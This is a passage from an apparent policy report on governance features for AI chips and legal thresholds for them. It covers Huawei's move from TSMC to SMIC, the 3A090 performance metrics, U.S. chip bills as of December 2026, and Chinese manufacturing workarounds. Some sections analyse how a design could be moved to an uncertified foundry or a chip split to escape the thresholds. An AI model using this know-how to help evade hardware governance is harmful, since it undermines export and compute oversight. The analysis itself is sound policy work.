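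A leading design would lose much of its value if it were made at a less advanced foundry. Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia is using for its Rubin GPU, has 224 million. The circuits on a full-size N3P die of 850 square millimetres would therefore take up about 1,700 on N+3, twice the largest die a foundry can print. Someone copying Rubin at SMIC would have to split each large die in two or leave out about half the circuits, and either would change the architecture as well as the layout.

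### Huawei's move from TSMC to SMIC

Huawei has moved production of its own AI chips from one manufacturer to another. It released the Ascend 910 in 2019, with a logic die made by TSMC, and lost access to TSMC in 2020 when the United States tightened its export rules. The next version, the 910B, first appeared in technical documents in October 2022. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that Huawei needed at least two years to redesign the chip and have it made in China.

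The redesign changed more than the layout. The 910B has 20 to 25 active AI cores, compared with 30 to 32 on the 910, and CSET suspects that low yields or scarce capacity at SMIC explain the reduction. Each core gained a second vector unit, and the cache that the cores share grew from 32 to 192 megabytes. Peak performance rose from 320 to 400 trillion operations per second, although CSET attributes a quarter of the increase to a change in how Huawei counted.

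Huawei had the original RTL code, the engineers who knew it and a close relationship with SMIC, so a thief would probably find the same job harder. But two years is a poor estimate of the time needed for the move alone, because Huawei was also improving the chip and had to wait for SMIC, which began shipping 7-nanometre chips only around mid-2021.

The physical evidence is weaker than it first appears. *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, from Tom's Hardware, includes die photographs showing that the compute die grew from 456 to 666 square millimetres even though the number of cores fell. The article mainly attributes this to SMIC packing transistors less densely. However, the research firm SemiAnalysis later reported that every 910B and 910C acquired by the U.S. government, TechInsights and others had TSMC dies. If TSMC also made the die in the photographs, the extra area must come mostly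 from Huawei's design changes, such as the larger cache. The size of SMIC's version is unknown, but 3DTested guesses it is close to 700 square millimetres.

SMIC eventually produced Ascend dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) counts dies from both SMIC and TSMC in Huawei's output and notes that the TSMC dies fit either the 910B or the 910C. Once a designer has adapted its design for a second foundry, it can evidently sell the same product with dies from either.

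The Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, is a clearer case of designing for SMIC. Epoch AI reports that its two logic dies measure about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. A simple model of yield is:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

If there were 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, 26 percent of the 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 45 percent of the 400-square-millimetre ones. The percentage would be lower still for a copied Nvidia design, because its dies are near the maximum size.

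### Features the chip can work without

The cost of leaving out the governance feature depends on how the designer built it in. Some features are separate from the computing function. For example, the arithmetic units would work the same way without the licensing scheme in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. A chip without it would be an ordinary accelerator, so nearly all the expense would come from moving the design to the new foundry.

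An integral feature does part of the chip's normal work. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes security blocks that might also perform additions or route data packets. Without these blocks the chip would give wrong answers, so anyone leaving them out would have to redesign and retest it. That would be very hard for someone who had only the layout, which shows where billions of transistors are but not what they are for.

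An integral feature would be much less of an obstacle for the original designer, who has the RTL code, the documentation and the tests. The paper points out that chip designers routinely use blocks from other companies and could add the security blocks in the same way. A team that can do that could also produce a version without them. The paper mainly considers a different adversary, a secret project with perhaps $1 billion that wants to unlock large numbers of finished chips. Integral features seem well suited to stopping that project, but they give little protection against someone with the complete source files and a willing foundry.

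### Who could do it, and what would reveal it

Finding a willing foundry is the hardest part. Ansari distinguishes between commercial firms, well-funded non-state groups and states, and considers supply-chain tampering the more serious threat from states because it can affect a whole production run. A firm or criminal group might steal a design, but it could not fabricate the chip itself. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a small number of plants make virtually all high-end AI chips. If the plants in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States were certified, the thief would need SMIC, and probably at least the tolerance of the Chinese government. There may eventually be more foundries to choose from, since Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei is building its own chip plants.

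Companies rarely publish the cost of moving a design, but the Chinese GPU designer Moore Threads' accounts give a rough sense of scale. The company spent 3.8 billion yuan, or about $520 million, on research and development from 2022 to 2024, according to Caixin Global (2025). That paid for much more than one transfer between foundries, but Nvidia's leading chips are more complex than anything Moore Threads sells. A state or a large company could afford to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, but most other groups could not.

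*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also proposes inspections for unauthorised designs, which could catch the altered version at a certified foundry before production. At SMIC, outsiders would have to obtain a finished chip and take it apart to find the alteration.

Teardowns can reveal a chip's major design blocks and cell libraries. TechInsights identified both in a SMIC-made bitcoin-mining chip by analysing its layout, according to its *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*. The same kind of analysis would probably expose an accelerator with Nvidia's blocks and SMIC's cells. Private laboratories can now do some of this work. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* reports that SemiAnalysis measured wires 32.5 nanometres apart in a Huawei phone processor made on N+3.

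Experts can disagree about who made a chip even after taking it apart. After a teardown of Huawei's Kunpeng 930 server processor, some reports named TSMC as the maker of its computing dies and others pointed to SMIC, according to TrendForce (2025). Checking for a missing feature can be even harder. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to its design code as an open research problem. But if the feature is meant to answer a challenge with a registered key, an inspector with access to a working chip could notice its absence without imaging.

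### Why a capable state would design its own chip

A state that could remove the feature from someone else's design and manufacture the chip would have little reason to do so. It would already have engineers able to rework one of the world's most complex chips, a foundry to make it and a supply of memory to go with it. With those, it could design its own accelerator without the feature. The new chip would suit the local foundry from the start, and the engineers would not have to work out how to change another team's design.

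China is already in this position. CSET was tracking more than 180 AI chip products from over 30 Chinese organisations when it published its analysis of the Ascend. These designers never included a governance feature, so they have none to remove. Their chips also weaken a premise of some proposals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that members of its proposed Secure Chips Agreement could require on-chip features because the latest AI chips come entirely from their territory. That may be true of the very best chips, but Ascend chips can also train and run models.

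The argument is weakest for a stolen design that is much better than anything the state could produce itself. On paper, Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the performance of the Ascend 950. Its two dies together have roughly 2.1 times the 950's die area, so the remaining factor of about 3.2 comes from everything else, including transistor density, clock speed, power and the design of the arithmetic units. A thief could gain at most the part that comes from the design. A close copy might also run Nvidia's software, which could be worth as much as the circuits.

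Even so, theft would have a limited effect on the mandate's coverage. The copies would use SMIC wafers and high-bandwidth memory that could otherwise go into Ascends, which lack the feature anyway. In the earlier estimate for 2026, a mandate covered 96 percent of new computing power from Nvidia and Huawei. If stolen designs tripled the computing power of Huawei's entire output, which is close to the most they could do, coverage would fall to about 90 percent. TSMC has twice sued SMIC for copying its technology, according to PhoneArena's *China's largest foundry raises alarm with production of basic 7nm SoCs*, but those disputes concerned chip manufacturing rather than accelerator design.

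A foreign subsidiary is another exception, because it may legally have its parent's current RTL code. It could adapt a leading design for an uncertified foundry without stealing the design or starting from scratch. A mandate could address this by holding the parent responsible for its designs wherever they go, since the parent would have a lot to lose at home. It could do much less about former employees. A former leader of Nvidia's China business founded Moore Threads (Shanghai Daily, 2024). SemiAnalysis' *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* describes many of the engineers at Biren, another Chinese chip designer, as veterans of Nvidia's Shanghai office. Their knowledge helps them create new designs, and no feature in Nvidia's chips can prevent that.

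A chip designed in one country may include design blocks licensed from companies in others. The original Ascend 910 had 16 processor cores compatible with the architecture of Arm, a British company, according to TechInsights. Designers also buy ready-made circuits for connecting to memory and other chips, often in versions for a particular foundry's process. If suppliers in member states had to build the governance feature into such blocks, a Chinese designer that wanted them would have to remove the feature or find substitute blocks. This could give a mandate some influence over chips from SMIC, but only through future licences and only until Chinese suppliers offered comparable blocks.

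## Legal definitions and the dispute over which chips count

A mandate has to specify which chips need the governance feature. The nearest working model is the definition the United States uses for export licences. The Commerce Department keeps a list of goods that need a licence for some destinations, and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. As of December 2026, the two chip bills closest to becoming law, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, both build on 3A090.

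### Two numbers from the data sheet

The main measure in 3A090 is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic step in matrix multiplication. Manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately on data sheets, so the speed they advertise is usually 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is the number of bits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied.

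Many accelerators run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, but multiplying speed by bit length cancels out the difference. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, and its TPP is about 15,800 either way. The rule excludes the higher "sparse" speeds that manufacturers also advertise, which assume that many of the numbers are zero. TPP is totaled across all the processing units in an integrated circuit, so dividing the work between two dies in one package does not lower it.

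The other measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

In the version in force on 1 January 2026, a data center chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any of these tests:

- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 2,400 and performance density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and performance density of at least 3.2

The regulation sorts these chips into two grades. The stricter grade, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The rest fall under 3A090.b.

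### Why Commerce rewrote the definition

Commerce's first definition, from October 2022, applied only to chips that both scored at least 4,800 on an early version of the TPP scale and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Within about a month, Nvidia had announced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same arithmetic performance but a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It later reduced the H100's link speed as well and called that version the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

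In October 2023 Commerce dropped the interconnect test, which brought both chips under control. It also added performance density, because with a TPP limit alone a buyer could avoid the rule by ordering a larger number of smaller chips, each below 4,800. A small chip made on a leading process has a modest TPP but a high density, so the lower thresholds cover it.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was just under the new thresholds for TPP and density. Its TPP was 2,368, and the threshold was 2,400. Its die was full-size, at about 814 square millimetres, but had much less usable arithmetic capacity than the H100, so its density was 2.9, and the threshold was 3.2. 3A090 did not cover memory bandwidth, which was 4 terabytes per second on the H20, compared with 3.35 on the H100. That bandwidth made the H20 a good chip for generating answers from trained models. In April 2025 the U.S. government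 told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence anyway, without rewriting 3A090.

### Silicon that the rule leaves out of the area

A designer might try to lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon to the package. The regulation prevents the cheapest way to do this by counting only logic dies made with non-planar transistors. Planar transistors lie flat on the silicon, and leading foundries replaced them with fin-shaped ones at around the 16-nanometre generation.

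A package with a TPP of 4,000 and 400 square millimetres of modern logic has a density of 10. If the designer added 2,200 square millimetres of older planar silicon, the density would still be 10, because the regulation does not count that area. Dividing by the whole area would give 1.5, and the package would appear to escape the regulation.

A planar die's arithmetic counts towards TPP, but its area is left out of the density calculation, so a package that mixes planar and non-planar dies looks denser than it is. For an accelerator made entirely of planar dies, the density formula would divide by zero. The 4,800 TPP test still works for such a chip, but below that level the density tests give no result. A mandate could avoid the problem by applying only a TPP threshold to all-planar chips. The US scheme for approved manufacturers also uses transistor counts, which don't depend on this formula.

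### How far Huawei would have to cut up an Ascend

The Ascend 950DT, a version of Huawei's 2026 flagship, performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,000 × 8 = 8,000, which is enough by itself for the chip to qualify. If its two logic dies measure about 400 square millimetres each, its performance density is 8,000 ÷ 800 = 10.

Suppose Huawei wanted to sell the same computing power in packages that escaped the definition. Cutting the design into equal parts reduces the TPP and the area together, so the density stays at 10 and each part remains covered until its TPP drops below 1,600. Five parts would have a TPP of exactly 1,600, which still counts. Huawei would need at least six. With fewer packages, it would have to lower the density by spreading the same circuits over more silicon:

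| Packages | TPP of each | Logic area each would need to escape | Total logic area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | Cannot escape | – |
| 2 | 4,000 | More than 2,500 mm² | More than 5,000 mm² |
| 3 | 2,667 | More than 1,667 mm² | More than 5,000 mm² |
| 4 | 2,000 | More than 625 mm² | More than 2,500 mm² |
| 5 | 1,600 | More than 500 mm² | More than 2,500 mm² |
| 6 | 1,333 | Any area | 800 mm², as now |

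Two packages would take more than six times the present amount of silicon, which makes little sense for a company short of SMIC wafers. Six packages would need no extra logic, but each would need its own memory and interposer, and much of the traffic that now stays inside one package would have to cross a board. The performance loss would depend on the links between packages.

ECCN 4A090 would not cover a server full of these small packages, because it applies to a computer only if one of the chips inside exceeds the 3A090 limits. A mandate could close this gap by adding up TPP across a board or server.

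Huawei's existing chips are also too powerful to be excluded on performance. Based on their 16-bit speeds, the original Ascend 910 and the 910B have TPPs of 5,120 and 6,400, both above the highest general threshold.

### What the two bills would count

Representative Bill Huizenga's original House bill of May 2025, the *Chip Security Act*, covers whatever Commerce classifies under 3A090, 4A090 and two related entries, along with any successor or substantially similar entry. The bill contains no performance figures, so if Commerce changes 3A090, it also changes which chips the bill covers.

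Huizenga offered a narrower version for the annual defense bill in June 2026, as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It excludes ordinary central processors, chips whose main job is routing network traffic, and chips not designed or marketed for data centers. It also places no duty on a company that fabricates a chip without designing it. TSMC would therefore not have to secure Nvidia's accelerators, which is almost the reverse of a manufacturing-stage mandate. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, or any location verification that would involve physically changing the hardware.

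The AI OVERWATCH Act deals with who may buy chips, and requires no feature in them. Senator Jim Banks introduced it on 30 April 2026 with two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2026). The official text from the U.S. Congress writes the three TPP and density tests into the statute. A draft of the same bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, sets out the alternative tests based on bandwidth in full. A chip also counts if it has any of the following:

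- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second
- interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100 gigabytes per second
- a combined total of at least 1,700 gigabytes per second

The H20 would be covered, since its memory bandwidth is almost three times the first figure, but the new tests would not change the answer for the Ascend. Huawei has announced 4,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 2,000 of interconnect bandwidth for the 950DT. Each of the six packages would have a sixth of that, about 667 and 333, or 1,000 combined. Each could triple its interconnect bandwidth to make up for the split and still stay below 1,700.

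The bill also defines a class of restricted chips, and Commerce would have to refuse every licence to export them to China. These chips have a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 21. Nvidia's H200 falls just outside the class, with the same TPP as the H100 and a density of about 19. A chip that first went on the market after 1 January 2026 is restricted if it meets any of the ordinary TPP and density tests. The bandwidth tests don't count towards restricted status, so a new chip with fast memory but little computing power would need a licence but could still get one.

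| | ECCN 3A090 | Chip Security Act, June 2026 version | AI OVERWATCH Act, April 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | TPP and performance density | Those in 3A090 and related entries | TPP, performance density, memory and interconnect bandwidth |
| Chips not meant for data centers | Exempt if TPP is below 4,800 | Exempt | Exempt |
| Result for a covered chip | Exporter may need a licence | Exported chip needs a security mechanism | Exporter needs a licence for China; Commerce must refuse it for restricted chips |

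### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither bill was law on 5 December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of both by July, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Representative Brian Mast had proposed adding AI OVERWATCH to the House defense bill in June, in another *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). His text has the same thresholds and gives Congress 30 days to block a proposed sale by joint resolution.

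On 14 July Banks announced that the bill was in the Senate's defense package. His statement, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), describes an 18-month extension of the ban on selling the most advanced chips, whereas the April text set no end date. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version.

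Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, and says negotiators expected to release the final package within days. The package looks likely to pass, since Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. But the negotiators have already changed AI OVERWATCH, as the 18-month limit shows, and they could change its definitions too.

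### Gaming cards

Without an exemption, 3A090 would cover even mid-range gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4070, released in 2023, has a TPP of about 1,860 and a performance density above 6. It is exempt only because Nvidia neither designs nor markets it for data centers. The regulation limits this exemption to chips with a TPP below 4,800, so 3A090 does cover the RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D for China, with a TPP just under 4,800. Both bills drop the limit and exempt any chip that isn't meant for a data center. An RTX 4090 would still be subject to 3A090 but not to the duties in the bills.

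Aarne and Petrie leave out consumer GPUs on the grounds that nobody could quietly gather enough of them. That reasoning is fairly sound for large projects. Matching the TPP of 100,000 H100s would take about 300,000 RTX 4090s. At 450 watts each, they would draw 135 megawatts before cooling. The cards also lack the fast links of data center accelerators. Covering consumer GPUs would require inspectors to deal with millions of owners who have no connection with frontier AI.

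The weakness is the phrase "designed or marketed". After the 2023 rule, Chinese workshops took the processors off gaming cards and remounted them on boards suited to servers, according to press reports at the time. A government that wanted to cheat could go further and have a company sell a real accelerator as a workstation card. American regulators can punish Nvidia for a misleading label, but rivals in a verification agreement can't punish each other's companies. A physical limit is harder to evade by relabelling, so a mandate could keep the 4,800 cap from 3A090, or exempt a chip only if its interconnect was too slow for a large cluster.

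### Thresholds that move

A fixed threshold covers more of the market every year because ordinary products improve. A gaming card with a TPP of 2,400 would reach 4,800 if its performance doubled. The United States faced the same problem in the 1990s and early 2000s, when it repeatedly raised the speed at which an exported computer needed a licence. Raising the threshold keeps a rule aimed at the most powerful chips and limits the number of companies that have to comply.

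The case for keeping or lowering the threshold is that old chips do not become less capable when new ones appear. Developers also find ways to train equally good models with less computation, so a thousand chips of a given type may be more worrying in five years than now.

Lowering the threshold late is especially awkward for a manufacturing mandate. An export authority can apply a lower threshold to the next shipment of an old product, but a mandate cannot apply one to chips that have already left the factory. If the threshold fell from 4,800 to 1,600, every existing data center chip between those figures would become a relevant chip without the feature, and measured coverage would drop immediately. Starting with a low threshold and raising it later is therefore safer than the reverse.

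AI OVERWATCH sets a higher threshold for old chips than for new ones. Commerce could license an H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, but would have to refuse a data center chip launched in 2027 with a TPP of 5,000. This stops Nvidia from designing a new product to sit just below 21,000, as it designed the H20 to sit just below 2,400, though the difference looks odd if the aim is only to limit computing power.

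### Who may change the numbers

Commerce can amend 3A090 by publishing a new rule, as it did when it replaced the 2022 definition after a year. The June version of the Chip Security Act instructs the Secretary of Commerce to revise the act's definition routinely, but only to keep it limited to data center products.

AI OVERWATCH is much stricter about changes to its technical figures. Commerce could not change them until 24 months after sending Congress a national AI strategy, which the bill requires it to write. It would then have to find that the change would not harm national security, consult the relevant committees at least 30 days ahead, update the strategy, and win a majority vote on the Operating Committee for Export Policy, a group of government agencies that reviews export licences.

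During the waiting period, Commerce could widen the bill's coverage but could hardly narrow it. Anything the department adds to 3A090 is automatically covered, but removing a chip from 3A090 makes no difference if the chip still meets the figures in the statute. This protects the definition from lobbying. It could also leave Commerce with an outdated test, because the bill fixes the TPP and density formulas as they stood on 1 January 2026.

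An international mandate would need a different way to set the thresholds. If one government could set them alone, it could choose thresholds that covered its rival's chips but not its own. If every member had to agree, a designer might exploit a gap for years while the members negotiated.

### Whether an imperfect threshold is good enough

Aarne and Petrie cite the shift from legal workarounds to smuggling after the 2023 revision as evidence that a threshold can work. If buyers will break the law to get a covered chip, the chips they can buy legally must be poor substitutes.

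The H20 complicates this argument. Nvidia designed it as a legal workaround after the revision, and Chinese companies bought it in large numbers until the licence requirement of April 2025, so smuggling and legal workarounds evidently went on at the same time.

The H20 also offers some support for their view. It had only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, so the rule did limit the performance it measured. The rule didn't measure memory bandwidth, a gap that the tests in AI OVERWATCH would close. On this view, an imperfect threshold can still be useful if it measures the right quantities and is corrected quickly. Corrections have been slow so far. Nvidia took about a month to announce the A800, and Commerce took a year to stop it. The H20 stayed outside the controls for about a year and a half after the 2023 revision.

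Manufacturers would have less reason to design around a mandate than around an export ban. Nvidia kept access to the Chinese market by avoiding the 3A090 thresholds, but avoiding a mandate would gain it only any extra amount customers would pay for a chip without the feature. Unless buyers strongly dislike the feature, adding it would usually cost less than reducing the chip's performance, so a threshold might work better in a mandate than it has in export control.

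### Chips that never cross a border

Even a good definition does not give the United States power over the chips it covers. Exporters use ECCN 3A090 to determine when to apply for a US licence, but SMIC can make an Ascend chip in Shanghai and Huawei can install it elsewhere in China without either company applying for one.

The United States claims some legal authority over foreign chips made with American technology. On that basis, the Commerce Department warned companies in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips could violate US export rules. The warning may discourage a data center in Malaysia from buying them, but it has little force inside China, where Commerce cannot inspect a plant or seize a server.

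Under AI OVERWATCH, the Ascend 950DT meets the definition of a restricted chip if it counts as first marketed after 1 January 2026, and Commerce would have to refuse a licence to send one to China. This would have no effect on the chip because it is made in China. The U.S. Senate draft addresses Chinese production by requiring the national strategy to estimate how many such chips China makes, how good they are, and what China could do if it relied on them alone.

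Definitions can therefore change reported coverage without changing which chips carry the feature. The earlier estimate of 96 percent of new computing power in 2026 would stay the same even if the legal definition described every Ascend chip exactly. If lawmakers counted only chips within American jurisdiction, reported coverage would rise to 100 percent, but nothing in Huawei's data centers would change.

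Foreign chips outside the rule could also lead to a waiver for American ones. The June version of the Chip Security Act requires Commerce to assess each year how competitive foreign chips are. The Secretary could then waive the security requirements for American products after finding that the requirements placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers had not dealt with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the requirements. The Secretary would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. If Huawei exported enough Ascends without security mechanisms, Nvidia could argue that it should be allowed to leave them out too.

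## Systems built from older processes and many weaker chips

The waiver would depend on how well foreign chips compete, which depends on the systems built from them as well as the chips themselves. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, admits that a single Ascend chip lags behind Nvidia's best but is confident in systems that link many of them, according to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*. Export controls keep the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. Huawei and SMIC try to compensate by printing each layer several times, joining or stacking dies, and connecting thousands of chips. These methods determine how useful the chips outside a mandate could be.

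### Printing a layer in several passes

The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC has to use older immersion machines, which shine 193-nanometre light through a layer of water. The closest spacing of lines that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

smallest spacing = 0.5 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. It is 1.35 for the best immersion machines, which can print lines no closer than about 71 nanometres apart in one exposure, and 0.33 for a standard EUV machine, which has a limit of about 20. The wires in Huawei's N+3 phone processor are 32.5 nanometres apart. An EUV machine could in theory print them in one exposure, but SMIC's immersion machines need at least three interleaved patterns, a technique called multi-patterning.

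Every extra pattern takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the previous one. A modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each on older machines, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). The think tank cites an estimate that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives reported yields for 7-nanometre chips of below 50 percent at SMIC and 90 percent at TSMC.

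High costs have not stopped production. The American Enterprise Institute expects China's existing machines to print all the logic dies Huawei wants in 2026. But multi-patterning gets harder with each generation, and Epoch AI doubts that SMIC can exceed the density of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

### Several dies in one package

A larger chip can make up for less dense transistors, and joining small dies avoids much of the yield problem that comes with large ones. At the defect rate in the earlier example, only 20 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 45 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies like the Ascend 950's. If Huawei tests the small dies first and joins two good ones, it gets more than twice as many working chips from the same wafers. But signals between the two halves have to cross the package, and an assembly mistake ruins several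 good parts at once.

Huawei's plans depend heavily on this method. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, is supposed to have four times the performance of the 950, but Epoch AI expects its transistors to be only about 20 percent denser. If nothing else improved, the 970 would need 3.3 times as much logic area, or about seven dies of the present size. If each die had a 99 percent chance of being mounted correctly, 93 percent of the packages would work, but only 70 percent would if that chance were 95 percent.

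Even if Huawei succeeds, the 970 would only come close to the peak performance of Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024. Nvidia uses the same method with denser dies.

### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit across two stacked dies. Hybrid bonding connects the dies by directly joining tiny copper pads on each. It fits in far more connections than the solder bumps inside an HBM stack, so a signal can travel a short distance vertically instead of crossing the chip.

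The first product is a phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched in autumn 2026. Huawei says density rose from 155 million transistors per square millimetre to 238 million, but the new figure counts the transistors in both layers and the area of only one. Die photographs described in 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) show two dies of about 121 square millimetres each, while the previous generation had a single die of 122. Each square millimetre of silicon therefore holds about 119 million transistors, 23 percent fewer than before. LogicFolding saves space and wiring but uses more silicon, a drawback for a company short of advanced wafers.

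How much logic Huawei has really folded is debatable. The lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits (Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*), but Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, reports that each major block spans both dies. The fastest processor core, for example, has most of its execution units on the upper die and its caches below them. About 80,000 vertical connections through the lower die take up 8 percent of its usable area. TechInsights, in *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, sees little new in the idea.

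Outsiders have measured the size and structure of the dies, but the gains of 41 percent in the power efficiency of the main processor cores and 13 percent in clock speed are Huawei's own figures.

An Ascend would be much harder to fold than a phone chip. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an accelerator draws hundreds, and the heat from one layer has to escape through or around the other. Yield would also fall if Huawei bonded whole wafers, because it couldn't discard the bad dies first. In Epoch AI's example, a 137-square-millimetre phone die yields 70 percent, so about half of two-die stacks would work. At the same defect density, a 400-square-millimetre Ascend die would yield 35 percent and a stack of two only 12 percent. Bonding individually tested dies would avoid most of this loss, but it is slower.

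Huawei (2026) expects its high-end chips to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Its Ascend line is not due to use LogicFolding until 2030, so the technique will not improve the accelerators that a mandate would miss in the next three years.

### Whether 14-nanometre logic can rival newer chips

Some Chinese experts think stacking chips could remove the need for the most difficult lithography. In November 2025, Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and a senior figure in China's semiconductor industry association, argued that 14-nanometre logic bonded to 18-nanometre memory could rival Nvidia's 4-nanometre GPUs, according to press reports. SMIC can make 14-nanometre chips with much less multi-patterning, so if this approach worked, it would greatly increase the supply of chips outside a mandate.

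The claim is weak for arithmetic. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, shows roughly what logic of this generation can do, since TSMC made it on a 12-nanometre process closely related to its 16-nanometre one. Blablová and Rahman list the V100 at 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 300 watts, and the H100 at 989 trillion and 700 watts. Eight V100s would match the listed speed of one H100 but draw 2,400 watts, more than three times as much. A modern design could improve on the V100, but stacking memory on the logic adds no arithmetic units.

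The case is stronger for memory bandwidth. In an ordinary package, data enters the logic die at its edges. Doubling the width of a die quadruples its area but only doubles its perimeter, so larger chips are harder to supply with data. Memory bonded to the face of the die can use the whole area for connections.

That would help most with generating answers from a finished model. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition for each answer in progress, so each answer takes about one operation per byte read. The number of answers a chip can work on at once before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck is therefore roughly:

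operations per second ÷ bytes read per second

With the H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, a chip with the V100's arithmetic speed would be limited by arithmetic rather than memory once it worked on about 37 answers at a time, compared with about 295 for the H100. The two would be about equally fast for small batches. A busy commercial service works on many answers at once, so it would still need more of the older chips.

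Wei's claim is therefore plausible for some inference but unconvincing for large-scale training. Settling the matter would require tests of a finished chip. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) quotes the Chinese economist Liu Gang, who sees promise in combining computing with memory but warns that a new architecture is not enough if manufacturing capacity can't keep up.

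### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei has made more progress by linking ordinary chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C accelerators in 16 racks. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes 48 servers with eight accelerators each. Each server also has four general-purpose processors and seven switch chips, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). One network connects the accelerators within the system, a second connects one system to another, and a third connects the system to the rest of the data center.

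A scale-up domain is the group of chips on a system's fastest network. Nvidia's has 72 GPUs in one rack, connected by copper cables. Copper works only over short distances, so Huawei uses optical fibre between racks. Any Ascend in the system can send data to any other at about 400 gigabytes per second, even when all are sending at once. A Blackwell GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second within its rack but only about 100 to another rack. Nvidia's links are more than twice as fast for a job that fits on 72 chips, but Huawei's are about four times as fast for a job spread over 384.

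The larger system uses much more power. Based on the chip figures in Blablová and Rahman, 384 Ascends at 700 watts each draw about 269 kilowatts and have a peak of 289 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia's 72 B300s draw 86 kilowatts and reach 180 quadrillion. The Ascends need nearly twice as much power for the same arithmetic, before counting switches, optical modules and cooling.

Those are peak speeds, which real jobs don't reach. A 910C's rated 16-bit performance is 76 percent of an H100's, but DeepSeek measured about 60 percent in its tests. Huawei counted more than 300 of these systems in use in September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). However, many of the 910C's logic dies came from TSMC, so the total is weaker evidence of what SMIC can supply.

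### The Atlas 950 SuperPoD

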